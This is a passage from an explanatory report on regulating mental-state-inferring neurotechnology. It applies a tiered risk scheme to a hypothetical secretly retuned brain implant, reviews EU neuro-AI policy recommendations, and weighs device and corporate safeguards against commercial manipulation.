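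The scheme applies when technology produces an estimate that can be linked to a person and that someone treats as evidence of that person's mental state. It applies even if the estimate is wrong, because an employer may reject an applicant over a false score. Better accuracy cannot justify secret use, because a manipulator gains more from an accurate estimate.

UNESCO recommended risk-based tiers without specifying how many, and Horiuchi proposes three, each adding to the duties of the tier below. Tier 1 covers low-risk voluntary uses, such as a mood diary that keeps its data on the user's phone. The maker must explain what the app infers and how uncertain those inferences are, and let the user stop using it or delete the data. Tier 2 covers invasive or closely integrated devices, continuous monitoring and vulnerable users. It requires evidence that the inference is valid for its purpose,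 explicit permission that the user can renew, and a way to pause. Tier 3 covers major decisions, such as those about jobs or credit, people who cannot realistically refuse, and interventions that could cause serious harm that is hard to reverse. It adds independent review and, for those interventions, fail-safe design and incident reporting.

Some practices are presumptively banned and not assigned to a tier. They include closed-loop interventions without consent that could materially redirect someone's treatment, bodily action, communication or reflective choice. They also include secret or coercive inference about a core attribute, such as mental health or religion, when it is used for a major decision or personalised manipulation. Anyone seeking an exception must show, among other things, legal authority, necessity and independent authorisation.

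### The retuned implant and the seven questions

Seven questions, asked in a fixed order, determine the result. The table applies them to the retuned implant.

| Question | Answer for the retuned implant |
|---|---|
| 1. Does technology produce an estimate of an identifiable person's mental state? | Yes. The implant estimates how depressed he is. |
| 2. Does a closed loop intervene without consent? | Yes. The estimate controls the stimulation, and he did not agree to its new purpose. |
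| 3. Is any part of this hidden from the person? | Yes. The vendor made the change in a routine update. |
| 4. Does the estimate feed a major decision about work, credit, health care or similar? | No. It does not decide his access to anything. |
| 5. Would refusal cost him something important that he could not get elsewhere? | Yes, if refusing the update meant losing support for the implant. |
| 6. Is the device invasive, closely integrated or always monitoring, or is the user vulnerable? | Yes, on every count. |
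| 7. Is a serious error that is hard to reverse foreseeable? | Probably. A bad setting could cause a relapse or mania. |

The answer to question 2 is enough for a presumptive ban. The vendor could argue that the change in mood is too slight to redirect the man's choices. This argument would probably fail, because Horiuchi gives altered stimulation as an example of a material intervention. Even if it succeeded, there would be a separate ground for a ban, because the vendor secretly used an estimate of the man's mental health to manipulate him. If neither ban applied, question 7 would probably put the implant in Tier 3.

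This result depends on the implant estimating his mood. A cruder stimulator could add a little current whenever he opened the service, without estimating any mental state. The answer to question 1 would then be no and the scheme would not apply, although the effect on him might be the same. The sleep headband might also fall outside the scheme, because its maker would argue that deep sleep is a bodily state and not a mental one.

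The virtual shopping street would pass question 1, because it estimates attention. But Horiuchi excludes low-impact changes to content from the closed-loop ban, and momentary interest in a jacket is not a core attribute. Continuous monitoring would put the street in Tier 2, so its operator would need the user's explicit permission for the sensing and would have to let the user pause it. That seems reasonable for a borderline case.

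The cruder stimulator is a good argument for the kind of rules about use that Muñoz defends in The Transmitter. Horiuchi describes regulating activities alone as the most serious alternative to the scheme, and agrees that such rules should take priority wherever lawmakers can define the harmful act directly. The scheme adds duties that apply before anyone has used an estimate to cause harm.

Nobody has validated the scheme empirically. Horiuchi describes the thresholds as provisional legal design and has not tested whether different reviewers would give the same answers or whether the duties would reduce harm. Self-assessment is another weakness, because the company that runs the loop would normally answer question 2 about its own product, and a vendor willing to hide an update could also record a false answer.

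### Regulating the infrastructure

Several companies may contribute to the same manipulation. Suppose a headband maker sells sleep recordings to a company that trains a brain foundation model, a cloud provider rents out the model, and a headset maker uses it to estimate shoppers' attention. A regulator who inspects only the headset would miss the earlier steps.

The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which independently advises the European Commission, addressed this problem in a statement of 8 September 2026. The Ethics Advice Mechanism's *Governing neuro-AI* sets out the group's case for regulating whole "neuro-AI infrastructures", including the devices, data pipelines, models, cloud services and business practices through which organisations collect brain data and turn it into products. The group argues that rules about individuals' data are too narrow for systems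 that can also adapt to people and influence them. Its comparison of these infrastructures' potential to that of large language models is a projection, and it accepts that many of the capabilities it discusses are still unevenly developed.

ERA Portal Austria's *Experts call for a new approach to Neuro-AI governance* (2026) lists five recommendations:

- define neural data and the inferences drawn from it in EU data-protection law, and strengthen their protection;
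- ensure that brain foundation models and related infrastructures develop responsibly;
- protect people from disproportionate control when others use such data or inferences in consequential contexts;
- build European capacity to govern these infrastructures in the public interest;
- carry out a "fitness check" of the EU laws that apply to neuro-AI systems.

Protecting inferences would narrow the gap Colarocco identified for psychological profiles, but only for profiles drawn from neural data. A fitness check could also look for practices that fall between several laws, as the headband's jingle probably does.

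The recommendations do not bind the Commission, and turning them into law could take years. Spreading responsibility across an infrastructure also lets each company blame another. Horiuchi's rule that responsibility follows control, regardless of contract terms, would reduce this problem. The headset maker would be responsible for how it used the attention estimates, and the model's developer for the limits it knew about.

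### Controls in the device and the company

Medical devices already have some of the controls that would make manipulation harder, but their makers designed them mainly for physical safety.

| Control | In medical devices now | Only proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on stimulation | Clinicians set maximum levels | Limits on what may trigger a change |
| User-held off switch | Many patients can stop stimulation | Return to approved settings without the vendor's help |
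| Log of changes | Some stimulation data, mainly for clinicians | Full record, with reasons, for patients and auditors |
| Approval of updates | Review of changes that affect safety or effectiveness | Review of who benefits from a change |
| Separate therapy and revenue goals | No specific requirement | Ban on tuning treatment with sales data |
| Test for preference shift | No specific requirement | Controlled test before release |

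**Limits.** Hard limits protect brain tissue better than they protect choices. Engineers estimate the risk to tissue partly from charge density:

charge density = current × pulse duration ÷ contact area.

A typical implant pulse for Parkinson's disease might be 3 milliamps for 60 microseconds through a contact of 0.06 square centimetres, which gives a charge density of 3 microcoulombs per square centimetre. Medtronic's programming software has traditionally warned clinicians when the charge density reaches 30 microcoulombs per square centimetre, so a vendor could retune an implant considerably without coming near that limit. Restricting the implant's inputs would be more useful against manipulation. If its controller accepted only brain signals, a clock and commands from the clinic, it could not respond directly when the patient opened an app.

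**Off switches.** Many people with deep brain stimulators have a handheld controller that turns the current off, and holding a magnet over NeuroPace's implant pauses its stimulation. These controls help someone who suspects a problem, but the man with the retuned implant doesn't suspect one. Switching off can also bring symptoms back, so a button that restored the last settings his doctor had approved would be safer. The vendor should not be able to disable that button remotely, and the man needs to know that he won't lose his treatment if he uses it. The European Brain Council's *European Charter for the Responsible Development of NeuroTechnologies* (2025) calls for lifelong continuity of care for people with neuroprostheses, which would make it easier for them to refuse an update.

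Device logs could help investigators detect manipulation. Medtronic's adaptive stimulator can store ten-minute averages of a brain signal and of the current it delivered for up to 60 days. An investigator could compare these records with the times a patient used the wellness service. But a closed-loop device may act hundreds of times a day, so an investigator would learn little from a list of pulses alone. The log would also need to record each change to the rule that chooses the pulses, who made it and what the software was set to maximise. The vendor must not be able to edit the log, and someone independent has to read it. Logs would also help expose intruders, provided the device is secure. The European Brain Council calls for rigorous hardware, software and data security, and since 2023 US law has required makers of connected medical devices to plan for finding and fixing security flaws.

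The FDA can approve a "predetermined change control plan" for device software that will change after approval. In the plan, the maker describes the changes, how it will test them and what risks they carry. The maker can then improve the device without a new application each time, but regulators rely on it to stay within the agreed limits. Regulators could also require makers to state the purpose of every update in writing and to get fresh consent from the patient whenever that purpose changes. A maker might lie about the purpose, but a false written statement would be easier to prove than an unrecorded motive.

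**Revenue goals.** Even a very small commercial reward can influence treatment. Suppose software chooses settings by maximising

reward = −S + λM,

where S is the patient's depression score, M is the minutes he spends on the paid service, and λ (lambda) is the weight given to those minutes. Two settings both bring his depression score down to 10, but he uses the service for 20 minutes under one and 50 under the other. With λ at only 0.001, the rewards are −9.98 and −9.95, so the software picks the setting that sells more. Where two settings treat the patient equally well, any weight above zero decides between them.

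Setting λ to zero removes this influence incentive from the formula, but the incentive can return through how S is measured. If the vendor counts activity in its own app as a sign of recovery, the software will again favour settings that increase use of the service. The people and programs that tune the treatment should therefore have no access to sales or usage data. This would also prevent a sales team from choosing the settings by hand.

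Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose company structures with a similar aim. An independent data trust would hold users' recordings and release them only for the users' benefit. Like the state consent rules, the trust would restrain only a company that needed the recordings. They also suggest review committees and public benefit corporations, whose directors may weigh a public purpose against profit. In Delaware, where many American companies incorporate, only shareholders can sue to enforce that balance, so a manipulated patient could not rely on it.

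A trustworthy label could reward companies that adopt such controls voluntarily. According to the International Brain Initiative's *EBC introduces the Seal of Responsible Neurotechnologies*, the European Brain Council planned to test its accreditation criteria in a closed pilot with selected organisations. The companies most likely to manipulate their users have the least reason to apply, although a missing seal would be more noticeable if the seal were well known.

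The most direct safeguard would be to test, before release, whether an update changes what people want. Testers would randomly assign users to the old or new settings without telling them which. Before and after the trial, they would measure how much users liked the vendor's service and a similar one from a rival. Successful treatment for depression might make users enjoy both services more, but if the new settings made them like only the vendor's service more, that would suggest manipulation.

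The number of users needed depends on the size of the shift. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual level of statistical significance, each group needs roughly

n = 16 ÷ d²,

where d is the difference between the groups divided by the standard deviation. A large shift of 0.8 requires 25 people in each group, while a small one of 0.2 requires 400. A headband maker could recruit 800 people, but a company with a few dozen implant recipients could detect only large effects. It could test each patient on both settings in turn, which needs fewer people, but a lasting shift from the first period would distort the results of the second.

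Because an average can hide harm to a minority, testers would also need to look for unusually large changes in individuals and repeat their measurements to separate those changes from chance. They should be independent of the company, because a sales team could use the same experiment to learn which settings worked best. If the device kept learning after release, they would have to repeat the test, since its software would no longer be the version they had approved.
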